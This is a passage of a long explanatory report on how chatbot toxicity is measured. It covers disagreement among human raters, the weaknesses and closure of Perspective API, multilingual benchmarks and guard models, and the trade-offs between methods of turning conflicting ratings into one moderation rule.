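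Perspective scores only the text, so it can't adjust for who wrote it. For texts containing the n-word, its scores were fairly close to what Black raters wanted when the author wasn't Black, but far higher than they wanted when the author was. It gave almost every text with that word a score of at least 0.40. Its mistakes with the f-slur included a tweet about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the word as British slang for cigarettes. Chance and colleagues nevertheless oppose having systems predict an author's identity, because that would encourage surveillance.

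The study was small and its raters were unusual, since the team recruited them through organisations for Black, queer and women AI researchers. The team doesn't claim that they represent whole communities. Some raters had grown up outside the United States or spoke English as a second language, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between countries. There were no out-group raters, so the results can't show whether outsiders would have agreed more or less. The study does show that insiders can judge the same reclaimed slur differently, even when they have similar professional interests.

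### Missing context

Raters often see a single sentence and have to guess its context. One tweet in the slur study used the b-word for women and said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé, another thought it was nonsense, and they labelled it differently. More context might have resolved their disagreement.

Suvarna and colleagues tested this by adding conversations to their posts. For each post, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a preceding comment and a reply, in both a harmful and a benign version. In one conversation, a comment asks whether all Asians love kung fu movies, the post claims that they do, and the reply praises the films. The researchers discarded poor examples and asked people to rate the remaining 4,302 posts with context.

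Conversational context changed many verdicts but didn't reliably reduce disagreement. Disagreement between in-group and out-group raters fell for posts about Asian and Black people and rose for posts about the other six groups. It rose mainly because in-group raters saw harm in the conversation that out-group raters missed. Labels that changed tended to go from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, Black people and women, and from toxic to harmless for posts about the other groups.

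The experiment shows that context can change a verdict, but not how often it does in real conversations, because the researchers asked for one harmful and one benign conversation per post. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) used real conversations. Three fluent speakers of each of six languages read Reddit comments in their original threads and said whether each comment might be toxic. Agreement averaged 0.42 and was 0.35 for English, so people still disagree a good deal even when they can all read the thread.

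The researchers then examined 47 English comments whose raters agreed about toxicity but described the implied message differently. Depending on the question, the raters initially gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected their own errors and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. For example, a comment about an earthquake in Turkey could imply both that Muslim Turks had suffered and that President Erdoğan had behaved badly. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but valid readings. These findings help explain why people disagree about what makes a comment toxic. They are less useful for explaining disagreements about whether a comment is toxic at all, because the researchers excluded comments whose toxicity was disputed.

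### The rater's own beliefs

Two people can understand a text the same way and still disagree about whether it is toxic. Sap and colleagues (2021) measured seven attitudes that might explain this, including support for the freedom to say offensive things, the belief that hate speech harms people, and "racist beliefs", meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities. They then asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing aimed at no group.

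How offensive raters found the anti-Black posts was more strongly related to their beliefs than to their race. Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs found the posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did conservatives (−0.37) and people who supported the freedom to say offensive things (−0.39). People who thought hate speech was harmful found the posts more offensive (0.45). On average, Black raters scored the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters scored them 3.59.

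Conservatives were more lenient about some text, but they found the swearing more offensive than liberals did (0.17), and people with traditional values were stricter still (0.25). A company therefore can't sort raters into strict and lenient groups and correct for the difference, because who is strict depends on the text.

In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, people with higher racist-belief scores again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, though the relationship looked weaker. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist. This may help explain the 2019 results, for which raters' race seemed the more obvious cause.

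The largest correlations need careful interpretation. One of the anti-Black posts states that "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal", which is close to what the scale for racist beliefs measures, and people can be expected not to find an opinion they share offensive. Each correlation also uses a person's average rating over five posts, which is easier to predict than their rating of a single post.

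### Do the differences survive a stricter test?

Many studies in this field treat every rating as a separate piece of evidence, which can make differences between groups look more certain than they are. In POPQUORN, a dataset of 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, 262 raters supplied about 50 ratings each. If one of the few older raters is unusually strict, her 50 ratings may look like 50 separate signs that older people are strict, even though they all come from one person.

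Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed POPQUORN and three other datasets with a model that gives each rater and each text its own term, as Saakyan and colleagues did in their study of cultural zones. They considered up to 5,264 possible effects, including rater characteristics, text features, and combinations of the two. The method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero and keeps only those that stand out clearly.

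Maurer and colleagues found no effect of any rater characteristic on its own in POPQUORN or in the second dataset, which concerns hate speech. POPQUORN's creators had reported effects of gender and age in 2023, and Maurer and colleagues think the new term for each rater in the model may explain the difference. Most of the effects they did find came from features of the texts, such as the number of hateful or negative words.

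But some combinations did survive. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of age alone would average these opposite effects and could find no effect of age. This supports the general lesson of *Annotators with Attitudes* that one has to consider both who is judging and what they are judging.

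Beliefs also predicted ratings better than demographics did. In the third dataset, D3CODE, the researchers split the raters into two random halves, and valuing care for others predicted ratings in both. Davani and colleagues had already found this link in the same dataset. In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether raters were fine with seeing a comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Those questions are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that the answers explain little about why raters disagree.

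Demographics may still have an effect. The method is deliberately cautious and can easily miss a small but real effect among thousands of candidates. Saakyan and colleagues did find an effect of cultural zone when they asked a narrower question with a similar model. But a pattern found in one set of raters may not hold for another. Only about half of the effects that survived in D3CODE appeared in both halves, even though the raters in each half had similar backgrounds and judged the same comments.

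### What a person's group reveals about their judgement

A more practical test is whether knowing a rater's demographics helps a model predict that rater's verdict. Earlier studies had mixed results. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, found that demographic information helped most when people mostly agreed about the training texts but disagreed about the test texts. More training data also helped, as did training data that included raters with the same combination of characteristics.

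Even in a favourable case, giving the model the raters' demographics helped only slightly. The researchers measured how often the model ranked a text that a rater called hateful above one that a rater did not. Guessing would score 50%. Adding demographics raised the score from 64.7% to 66.0%. Shuffling the demographics among the raters removed the gain, so the model had learned a real link between demographics and ratings. In a less favourable case with the same dataset, demographics made no difference.

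Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They divide each verdict into three parts:

verdict = baseline for the text + shift for the rater's demographics + individual remainder

Demographics can't predict the remainder, but averaging can shrink it. If its variance for one person is σ², its variance for the average of n people is σ²/n. Suppose a text divides people evenly, but one group's rate of objection is 10 percentage points higher than the baseline. Ignoring the group adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error. When a model predicts one person's yes-or-no verdict, the remainder adds 0.25, so knowing the group removes only about 4% of the error. When the model predicts the average of 25 people in the group, the remainder adds only 0.25/25 = 0.01, so knowing the group removes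 half the error.

The results fit this account. Wang and colleagues tested language models on D3CODE, POPQUORN and the chatbot conversations in DICES, with and without a profile of each rater. For models that received only instructions, the profile barely changed accuracy on individual verdicts (58.7% without it, 58.9% with it). But when the researchers averaged the predictions for all of a text's raters, the profile reduced the squared error from 0.191 to 0.132. For models that also had extra training, the profile slightly reduced accuracy on individual verdicts but still improved the averages.

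Not all of that improvement comes from information about particular groups. Without profiles, the models predicted for 37% of the texts that fewer than one person in ten would object. With profiles, that share fell to about 26%, closer to the true 17%. Mentioning a rater's background seems to make a model predict more disagreement, which helps even if the model has little information about how each group differs. When the researchers tested whether models could identify the texts a given group would find unusually offensive, the best results were less than four percentage points above chance.

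Knowing which group a person belongs to helps little in predicting how they will rate a text, and the human ratings are the most direct evidence of this. No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Pairs of raters agreed 63–71% of the time overall, and sharing a characteristic changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points. Using a group's average to predict each member's view is called the ecological fallacy, and in this field it would often give the wrong answer.

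Group membership is still useful for deciding whom to ask. Members may recognise a coded insult that outsiders miss, and they are the ones it hurts. But a company needs to ask more than a few of them. If 60% of a community would object to a text, one member chosen at random will give the minority view 40% of the time. A majority vote of three members, the number *ModelCitizens* used for each post, will go against the community's majority 35% of the time. This falls to 27% with nine members and about 15% with 25.

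## Can toxicity be measured by a score, and does the score hold across languages?

A company can't ask 25 people about every answer its chatbot gives, so it uses software that predicts what people would say and expresses the prediction as a score. Toxicity scores are useful for sorting large amounts of text, but they don't measure how bad a text is, and the same score can mean different things in different languages.

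### From ratings to a score

Perspective API was the standard toxicity-scoring tool for most of the past decade. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026. It is free, accepts short texts in 18 languages, and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

A score like Perspective's starts with raters, who read a large number of comments and label each one as toxic or not. The developer then trains a classifier on those labels, so that it gives high scores to texts that resemble the ones raters called toxic. Whoever uses the classifier picks a threshold for treating a text as toxic, such as 0.5 or 0.7. Jigsaw controlled the labeling and training, and Perspective's users controlled only the threshold.

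Jigsaw built Perspective for comment sections, but AI developers soon adopted it. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering lead names Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that used it to check their models' outputs and to remove harmful text from training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter the models' training data.

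Many evaluations use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 English sentences from the web, released in 2020. RealToxicityPrompts splits each sentence into an opening (the prompt) and a continuation. Researchers typically have a model continue each prompt 25 times and score each result with Perspective. One common measure is the share of prompts for which at least one of the model's continuations scores above 0.5. This measure magnifies small risks. If each continuation has a 2% chance of scoring above 0.5, the chance that at least one of the 25 does is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

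### What was wrong with Perspective's scores?

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for raters let them call a comment toxic if it met either condition. Raters could therefore label as toxic an obscene joke between friends, which is rude but drives nobody away, or a calm statement that the reader's religion is false, which might drive people away without being rude. Neither is toxic under the public definition, but the classifier learned from the raters' labels.

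The second test is doubtful anyway. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there, so some toxic content seems to make people stay longer. The test fits a chatbot even less well, because a user who asks for taunts about a classmate is unlikely to leave after getting them.

Perspective also ignores context, including who wrote a text and what came before it, which is one reason it scored reclaimed slurs incorrectly. And it scores only the first 501 characters, an undocumented limit. This matters little for short comments, but a chatbot's answer is often much longer, and an insult after that point would not affect the score.

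The number itself is easy to misread. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a text is worse than one with a score of 0.6, only that the classifier is more confident that it is toxic. Nor does it mean that 90% of such texts are toxic. Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a set of comments of which half were toxic, and real text is rarely like that. Suppose a score of 0.9 is exactly right for the half-and-half set, so the odds that a text is toxic are 9 to 1. If only 1% of a chatbot's outputs are toxic, the odds for an output with that score are

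(0.9/0.1) × (0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.09

which is a probability of about 8%. A developer that counted every output above 0.9 as toxic could greatly overestimate how often its model misbehaves.

Finally, Jigsaw retrained the classifier without always telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and compared the results with the scores published in 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). Although the texts were the same, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The researchers reported a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but the counts in their table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

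Model rankings changed too. HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models, had scored 37 models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, 24 models changed places on the main toxicity measure, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain its scoring model, since slurs and coded language change. But nobody outside Jigsaw could tell which version had produced a score, so an apparent improvement in a language model might only reflect a change in the scoring.

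These faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published more about its classifier, Perspective, than most companies do about theirs. The alternatives were often worse. *HateDay* (2024) tested classifiers on a representative sample of one day's tweets, and Perspective beat the open hate speech classifiers in every language but German. Even so, its average precision was only 44.3%. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, averaged over different thresholds. All the classifiers did much worse on these tweets than on the academic datasets that researchers usually test them on.

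### When one tool is both filter and judge

A developer that uses Perspective both to filter training data and to test the finished model will not find Perspective's mistakes. Suppose Perspective gives high toxicity scores to friendly posts in African American English, as classifiers have often done. The filter removes many of those posts, so the model learns less about the dialect. In testing, the model rarely writes in the dialect and gets a low toxicity score, and the developer can't tell from that score that anything is missing.

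Perspective also misses some coded hate, which stays in the training data. The model may learn to write it, and Perspective will miss it again in the model's output.

Some researchers even trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores and then tested them against Perspective. In that test, a classifier that copies Perspective's mistakes looks more accurate than one that corrects them. Hartmann and colleagues make a convincing case that this circularity exists, but they don't measure how much it has changed finished models, and later training might undo some of the damage. The obvious precaution is to grade a model with human ratings, or at least with a classifier trained on different labels from the filter's.

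### The same insult in another language

Perspective's errors also vary by language. According to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. With a threshold of 0.7, a filter would block the English insult and let the Hindi one through. *Toxic Bias* (2023), whose tests included tweets and Wikipedia summaries, found that Perspective scored German too high, rating it as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

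A separate threshold for each language would help, but setting one requires labelled data in that language. Thresholds chosen on English data don't transfer reliably. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested such thresholds on current models that return a probability for each possible answer. The thresholds were meant to limit errors to 5% of the answers a model was confident enough to give. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, six models had error rates of 7.8–12.4% in German and French, and higher rates in languages with little text on the web. On a second task, errors stayed near 5%, but the models gave fewer confident answers outside English. Neither task concerns toxicity, but a moderation filter with an English threshold could plausibly fail in either way.

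Another option is to translate everything into English and use an English classifier. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) notes that this can work fairly well because English classifiers are the most mature. But translation can remove an insult or add one, and it is least reliable for dialects and text that mixes languages.

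### Adapting toxic prompts to 28 languages

*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) adapted about 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts into 28 languages to test models without relying on machine translation. One professional translator per language replaced American references with local ones where that made sense. George Washington, for example, could become Toussaint Louverture in Haitian French.

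The team also collected 50–100 culture-specific prompts for each language except English. Each prompt had to contain no openly toxic words, be hard to translate into English, and be able to elicit an output that would offend a native speaker. One Thai example is a question about the role a monarch plays in a country. The question is harmless in most places, but a careless answer could upset Thai readers and might cause legal trouble.

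Three other people per language then rated every text for overall toxicity, from 1 to 5, and for seven specific harms, from 1 to 3. The harms included insults, bias and microaggressions (subtle slights such as asking someone where they are "really from"). All the raters could consult the same statement of values when in doubt, which may have made the languages look more alike. Agreement between raters averaged 0.62, much higher than in the studies of divisive comments, partly because many of the prompts are blatantly abusive.

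A list of toxic words caught only about 24% of the toxic prompts, and an even smaller share of the culture-specific ones. The main question was whether language models could judge toxicity better.

### High accuracy, low agreement

The researchers gave ten language models the raters' instructions and compared the models' ratings with the human majority. Many of the models seemed accurate. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, matched people's exact ratings most often, but it fell to second-last place when the researchers corrected for chance agreement.

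Both results can be true because most of the texts in RTP-LX are harmful. The table shows this with invented numbers. People labeled 90 of 100 texts toxic and 10 harmless, and each of three judges agrees with those labels on 90 of the 100 texts.

| Judge | Toxic texts it gets right (of 90) | Harmless texts it gets right (of 10) | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Corrected agreement |
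|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything toxic | 90 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Rarely calls a text harmless | 88 | 2 | 90% | 86.8% | 0.24 |
| Makes real distinctions | 82 | 8 | 90% | 77.2% | 0.56 |

The corrected figure, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each label. The third judge calls 84 texts toxic and 16 harmless, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 77.2% of texts. Its kappa is (0.90 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772) = 0.56. The first judge has learned nothing about toxicity, yet its raw agreement is just as high. (RTP-LX uses a weighted version of kappa, which penalises large differences on a scale more than small ones.)

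Some of the ten models behaved like the first judge. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, often gave the same rating whatever the text, and it found something harmful in up to 40% of continuations that people had deliberately written to be harmless. GPT-4 Turbo did best after the correction, but its agreement with people was still about 0.22 lower than people's agreement with each other. All ten models were better at recognising violence, sexual content and insults than microaggressions, bias and attacks on identity.

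These models date from 2024 and today's are much stronger, but a high rate of matching verdicts can still be misleading. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models would give the same verdict on an answer after it was translated into another language. On answers giving financial and similar advice, one judge's safety verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but its agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09, because it called nearly every answer safe. On answers to requests about violence and other obvious harms, another judge's verdicts matched slightly less often (97.4%), but its corrected agreement was far higher (0.79).

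Corrected agreement can also mislead, because a few changed verdicts can push it close to zero when almost every text has the same label. A developer should look at both raw and corrected agreement, and above all at how many toxic texts and how many harmless ones the judge labels correctly.

Language models can judge toxicity well when the answer is clear. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 93–99% of hate speech test cases in English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. However, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), based on a joint testing exercise, recommends human oversight for subtle harms and mixed signals. A model could classify the obvious cases and leave the rest to people who speak the language, if it can distinguish between the two.

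### Do local ratings match English ones?

RTP-LX, which has grown since 2024, lets researchers compare ratings of the same item in different languages. In November 2026, Šuppa and Kopčan compared the English versions of 200 source items with 37 other language versions, using the median of the three local ratings as the label. The toxicity labels matched exactly in 45.7% of the 7,400 pairs and were at least two levels apart in 16.7%. Exact matches ranged from 23% in Slovak to 58% in Brazilian Portuguese. Local labels were on average 0.27 of a level lower than the English ones.

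This looks like strong evidence of cultural difference, but three raters per language can't separate culture from translation and chance. Suppose half of all people would rate a text 3, a quarter would rate it 2, and a quarter would rate it 4. The median of three random people is then 3 about 69% of the time, and 2 or 4 about 16% of the time each. Two such panels match exactly in only

0.69² + 0.16² + 0.16² ≈ 52%

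of cases, even though they come from the same population. Under the same assumption, the two panels would be two levels apart only about 5% of the time, so the real figure of 16.7% suggests that something else is going on, unless raters are much more erratic than this.

The lower average is also less reliable than one would expect from 7,400 pairs, because every comparison uses the same English labels, which come from three people per text. If those raters were unusually strict, the ratings of all 37 other versions would look lenient.

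Leniency doesn't fit the other results well, either. Local raters gave slightly higher scores than the English raters for all seven specific harms, including insults, bias and violence, yet rated the texts less toxic overall. People in different countries may use the word "toxic", or the five-point scale, differently, or the translators may have changed some texts. A second panel rating the same texts in each country would show how much of the difference is due to chance, and bilingual people rating both versions would help isolate the effect of translation.

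Current models are bad at predicting these labels. Šuppa and Kopčan compared each model's probabilities with a guess based on how common each rating was in that language. The best model reduced the squared error by only 7%, and four models did significantly worse than the guess. The labels are noisy, so even an ideal model would make many errors. But a developer can't assume that a model that does well on other tasks in English will predict what local readers find toxic.

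### The newest safety classifiers

Most new multilingual classifiers are "guard models", which check a chatbot's requests or answers for many kinds of harm, from weapons instructions to hate speech. Some don't try to measure toxicity in the sense used here. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) left RTP-LX out of its tests because recognising abusive speech is a different task from recognising a dangerous request. A guard model can therefore have excellent safety scores without being good at detecting insults.

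*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several guard models on RTP-LX and on a new benchmark based on AI regulations and official guidelines from 13 jurisdictions. The table gives the models' F1 scores.

| Guard model | Toxic prompts (RTP-LX) | Answers that may break regional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-8B | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| PolyGuard | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.80 | 0.61 |
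| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

The top scores on RTP-LX are less impressive than they look, because if 90% of a test's items are toxic, a classifier that labels everything toxic has an F1 score of 0.95. The low scores in the last column are also easy to misread, because the regional rules go well beyond toxicity and the answers are deliberately borderline. Of the six models, only gpt-oss-safeguard, which can read a written policy, received the rule it was supposed to apply. The other five applied a general idea of harm instead.

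Tests that match hateful texts with similarly worded harmless ones are harder to pass by guessing. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) used such texts to test five open systems, including two current guard models, in eleven languages. It measured how often each system ranked a hateful text above a harmless one, and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew as the systems improved. One of the five systems both flagged the most harmless text and missed the most hate in the same language.

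Sabadin and colleagues also found that a system can appear fairest in the language it handles worst. A classifier that rarely flags anything in a language makes few false positives there, but it also misses most of the hate. Anyone who reports only how often harmless text gets blocked will overlook the missed hate.

Overall scores are still rising. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a classifier, released in November, that checks a chatbot's answers as the chatbot writes them. The multilingual version has an F1 score of 83.1 out of 100 across 17 languages, compared with 78.1 for the best earlier model.

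Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of their English classifier had learned to classify the request instead of the answer. When they tested it on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. A classifier with this flaw could flag a polite refusal to write taunts because the user had asked for taunts. Extra training that included such answer pairs reduced false positives by 38%.

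Translated training data also limits what these classifiers can learn. *Opir* (2026) describes an open classifier for toxicity and other harms that was trained on machine translations into 23 languages, and acknowledges that some culturally specific harms have no English equivalent. Insults translated from English would not include the Thai question about monarchs, for example.

### After Perspective API

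Perspective has no direct replacement. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen, and it offers users no help moving to another one. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, people who ask what to use instead are advised to switch to general language models.

Hartmann and colleagues find problems with all the main alternatives. Detoxify is open and free, but it covers only seven languages and was trained on Jigsaw's data, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It also tends to treat swearing as toxic whatever the tone. OpenAI's moderation service is free too, but OpenAI can change the model without changing its name, which would cause the same problem that Pozzobon and colleagues found. Guard models such as Llama Guard are more flexible because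 users can supply their own definition of harm, but two companies that use the same model with different definitions will get scores that aren't comparable.

Perspective is closing soon, and researchers will then be unable to use it to score a new model's outputs. Anyone who wants to compare a 2027 model with a 2023 model on RealToxicityPrompts will have to score both models' outputs with the same new tool. Researchers can still test a new classifier against Perspective's old scores, because Hartmann and colleagues have published them for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

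For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human ratings where possible, and otherwise open classifiers whose exact version researchers can record. They also want developers to publish results for each language separately, since an average can hide failures like those in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Their most ambitious proposal is to have the score reflect the share of people who would call a text toxic, rather than the classifier's confidence. A score of 0.5 would then mean that readers are split. Training and checking such a score would require far more than three raters per language.

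## How can conflicting judgements be turned into one rule?

Any method of turning conflicting judgements into one rule favours somebody. A company can use the same ratings to justify allowing a text or blocking it, depending on how much weight it gives each rater. Before collecting ratings, it also has to decide whether to ask raters for their own opinions or ask them to apply a rule.

### Recording opinions or applying a rule

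*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of labelling texts. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own opinions, which produces a kind of detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply a written rule even if they disagree with it.

Descriptive labels suit a company that wants to learn how many people object to an output and who those people are. But getting a representative range of views takes dozens or even hundreds of raters for each text, and the labels are a poor basis for training a classifier to enforce a policy, because the raters weren't following a single policy.

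Prescriptive labels suit enforcement. If two raters apply the same rule and reach different verdicts, either one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the company can fix either problem. The rule is also written down, so outsiders can criticise it. But somebody has to choose the rule first, and the labels won't show who would have chosen a different one.

Mixing the two methods produces labels that are good for neither purpose. Suppose a company asks raters whether some posts are "hateful" without defining the word. One rater applies the UN's definition and doesn't flag a joke about a religious doctrine, while another flags it because it offends him. Nobody can tell from the labels whether they disagree about the joke or about the task. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets at the time had this problem.

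They tested the difference by giving 200 tweets to three groups of 20 raters. Raters asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed 73.9% of the time. Raters given detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time, and a control group given only a short definition of hate speech agreed 72.5% of the time. A short definition therefore seems to have very little effect on agreement, which weakens the idea that reading the UN's definition made Lee and colleagues' raters agree more than those in D3CODE. High agreement shows only that raters applied the guidelines consistently, which they could also have done with bad guidelines.

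*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) suggests that raters also record which guideline they relied on for each text. If a company later changed its rule on religious jokes, for example, it could find the labels that depended on the old rule.

A company can use both methods as long as it keeps them apart. It can survey opinions to help it choose a rule, and then have other raters apply the rule to produce training data.

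### What are the raters' opinions for?

A company that collects opinions still has to decide how binding they are. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for the people whose ratings train language models. Raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, much as in prescriptive labelling. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their verdict counts because of whom they represent, like a vote in a legislature.

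How a company should treat dissent depends on the role it gives raters. If it wants them to extend its own judgement, it can reasonably drop those who keep disagreeing with it. If it wants evidence of community standards, dropping them distorts the evidence, and the company should record what share of people object instead of reducing their answers to a single yes or no. If it gives raters authority, it needs a representative sample and has to accept some verdicts it dislikes.

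Coyne finds that developers often confuse these roles. When OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings, it favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers. But it also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that different groups would find sensitive, which matters more if the raters are supposed to know something the researchers don't.

For offensiveness, Coyne recommends treating ratings as evidence of community standards. That seems right for ordinary insults but is less satisfactory when a community looks down on some of its own members, because a survey showing that most people hold a view doesn't establish that a model should follow it.

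### Four ways to count the same ratings

Suppose 100 raters judge one text, and the company blocks any text that more than half of them find toxic. Group A has 70 raters, of whom 10% object. Group B has 20, of whom 40% object, and group C has 10, of whom 90% object. That makes 7 + 8 + 9 = 24 objections.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which combines simulated opinions from different groups, gives formulas for two of the obvious ways to count. If pᵢ is the share of group i that objects, wᵢ is the group's weight and n is the number of groups, then

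weighted share = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

equal-weight share = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Setting each weight to the group's share of the raters gives the ordinary pooled result. The table compares these two methods with two others.

| Method | Share that counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority | 24% | Allow |
| Equal weight per group | (10 + 40 + 90) / 3 ≈ 47% | Allow |
| Only the targeted group counts | 10% if the text is about A, 40% if B, 90% if C | Block if it is about C, otherwise allow |
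| Objection by any one group | 90%, the highest in any group | Block |

The usual method is to pool all the raters' judgements and follow the majority. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, calls this a major source of discrimination because it treats minority opinions as noise. The result also depends on whom the company recruited. With 10 raters from A and 70 from C, and the same opinions within each group, 72% would object and the text would be blocked.

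If the raters do represent the users, a reasonable defence of majority rule is that everyone sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Coyne notes that this defence is strongest when people vote on many issues and so have other chances to be in the majority. It is much weaker for a small group that is outvoted whenever a text insults its members.

Equal weighting helps small groups, but the result depends on how the company draws the groups. Suppose C consists of Muslim raters, and the company splits it into Sunni and Shia groups. If 90% of the raters in each new group object, the equal-weight share rises from 47% to 57.5% and the text is blocked, although no rater has changed their mind. Equal weighting also gives each rater in a small group more influence. One careless rater in C moves the equal-weight result by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for one in A.

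Counting only the targeted group's judgements gives the decision to the people the text could hurt most. It can also make a policy more lenient, since Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders often saw harm where the group did not. A milder version gives the targeted group half the total weight. If the text is about C, the result is about 53%, which is enough to block it. But both versions require someone to identify the target first, which is difficult for a joke that sets Hindus against Muslims and impossible for swearing aimed at nobody.

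The company could also keep the pooled count and lower its threshold to 20%, which would block the text. But this would also block a text that a fifth of every group finds mildly offensive, such as a crude joke, and the company may not want to treat the two alike.

### Should one group's objection be enough?

The any-group method gives minorities the most protection. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) offers some evidence that they need it. It used models to infer which safety rules different demographic groups seemed to follow. Most groups had rules that picked out texts the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. A model trained only on majority labels would not learn those rules.

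The first problem with this method is accidental objections. Suppose every group has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless text by mistake, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one group flags it is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% with 4 groups, and

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% with 20 groups.

A company that consulted more groups to be more inclusive would therefore block more harmless text. The totals would be lower if the same confusing phrase misled several groups at once. A 5% error rate is plausible for small panels. If each rater had a 25% chance of mistakenly objecting to a harmless text, a majority of a nine-person panel would object about 5% of the time.

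Even if nobody makes a mistake, the any-group method has a second problem. The more groups a company consults, the less its model can write about subjects on which they disagree. Suppose a user asks for a toast to two grooms, and most people in one group find any celebration of a gay wedding offensive. The method would block the toast, although it insults nobody and only treats the couple like any other. If another group objected to a sermon against gay marriage, the model couldn't write that either.

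Defenders of the method can reply that missing an unsafe text can be a serious error, and that only about a tenth of the items in most of Saakyan and colleagues' datasets were judged unsafe by just one value group. This is a good reason to look at those items, but one group's objection doesn't have to lead to a ban. The company could instead send the text to a reviewer or reword a rule. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* presents its method as a way to take every group's concerns into account, and leaves combining them to other methods.

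More raters would also reduce accidental flags. If each rater still had a 25% error rate, a panel of 25 would wrongly object to a harmless text less than 0.4% of the time, and at least one of 20 such panels would object to about 7% of harmless texts. That would take 500 people per text, so it is realistic only for a small number of test cases. Smaller panels remain unreliable, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges this problem in the hate speech dataset it studied, which had three raters per post.

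Adding raters wouldn't help with the wedding toast, because they would only confirm that the group objects. A company could count a group's objection only when the text attacks that group, or it could use human rights to limit what any group may veto. Either limit would allow the toast, but the company would then be deciding which objections are legitimate, and the any-group method was supposed to leave that kind of judgement to the groups.

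The method therefore seems much better for finding texts that need attention than for deciding what happens to them.

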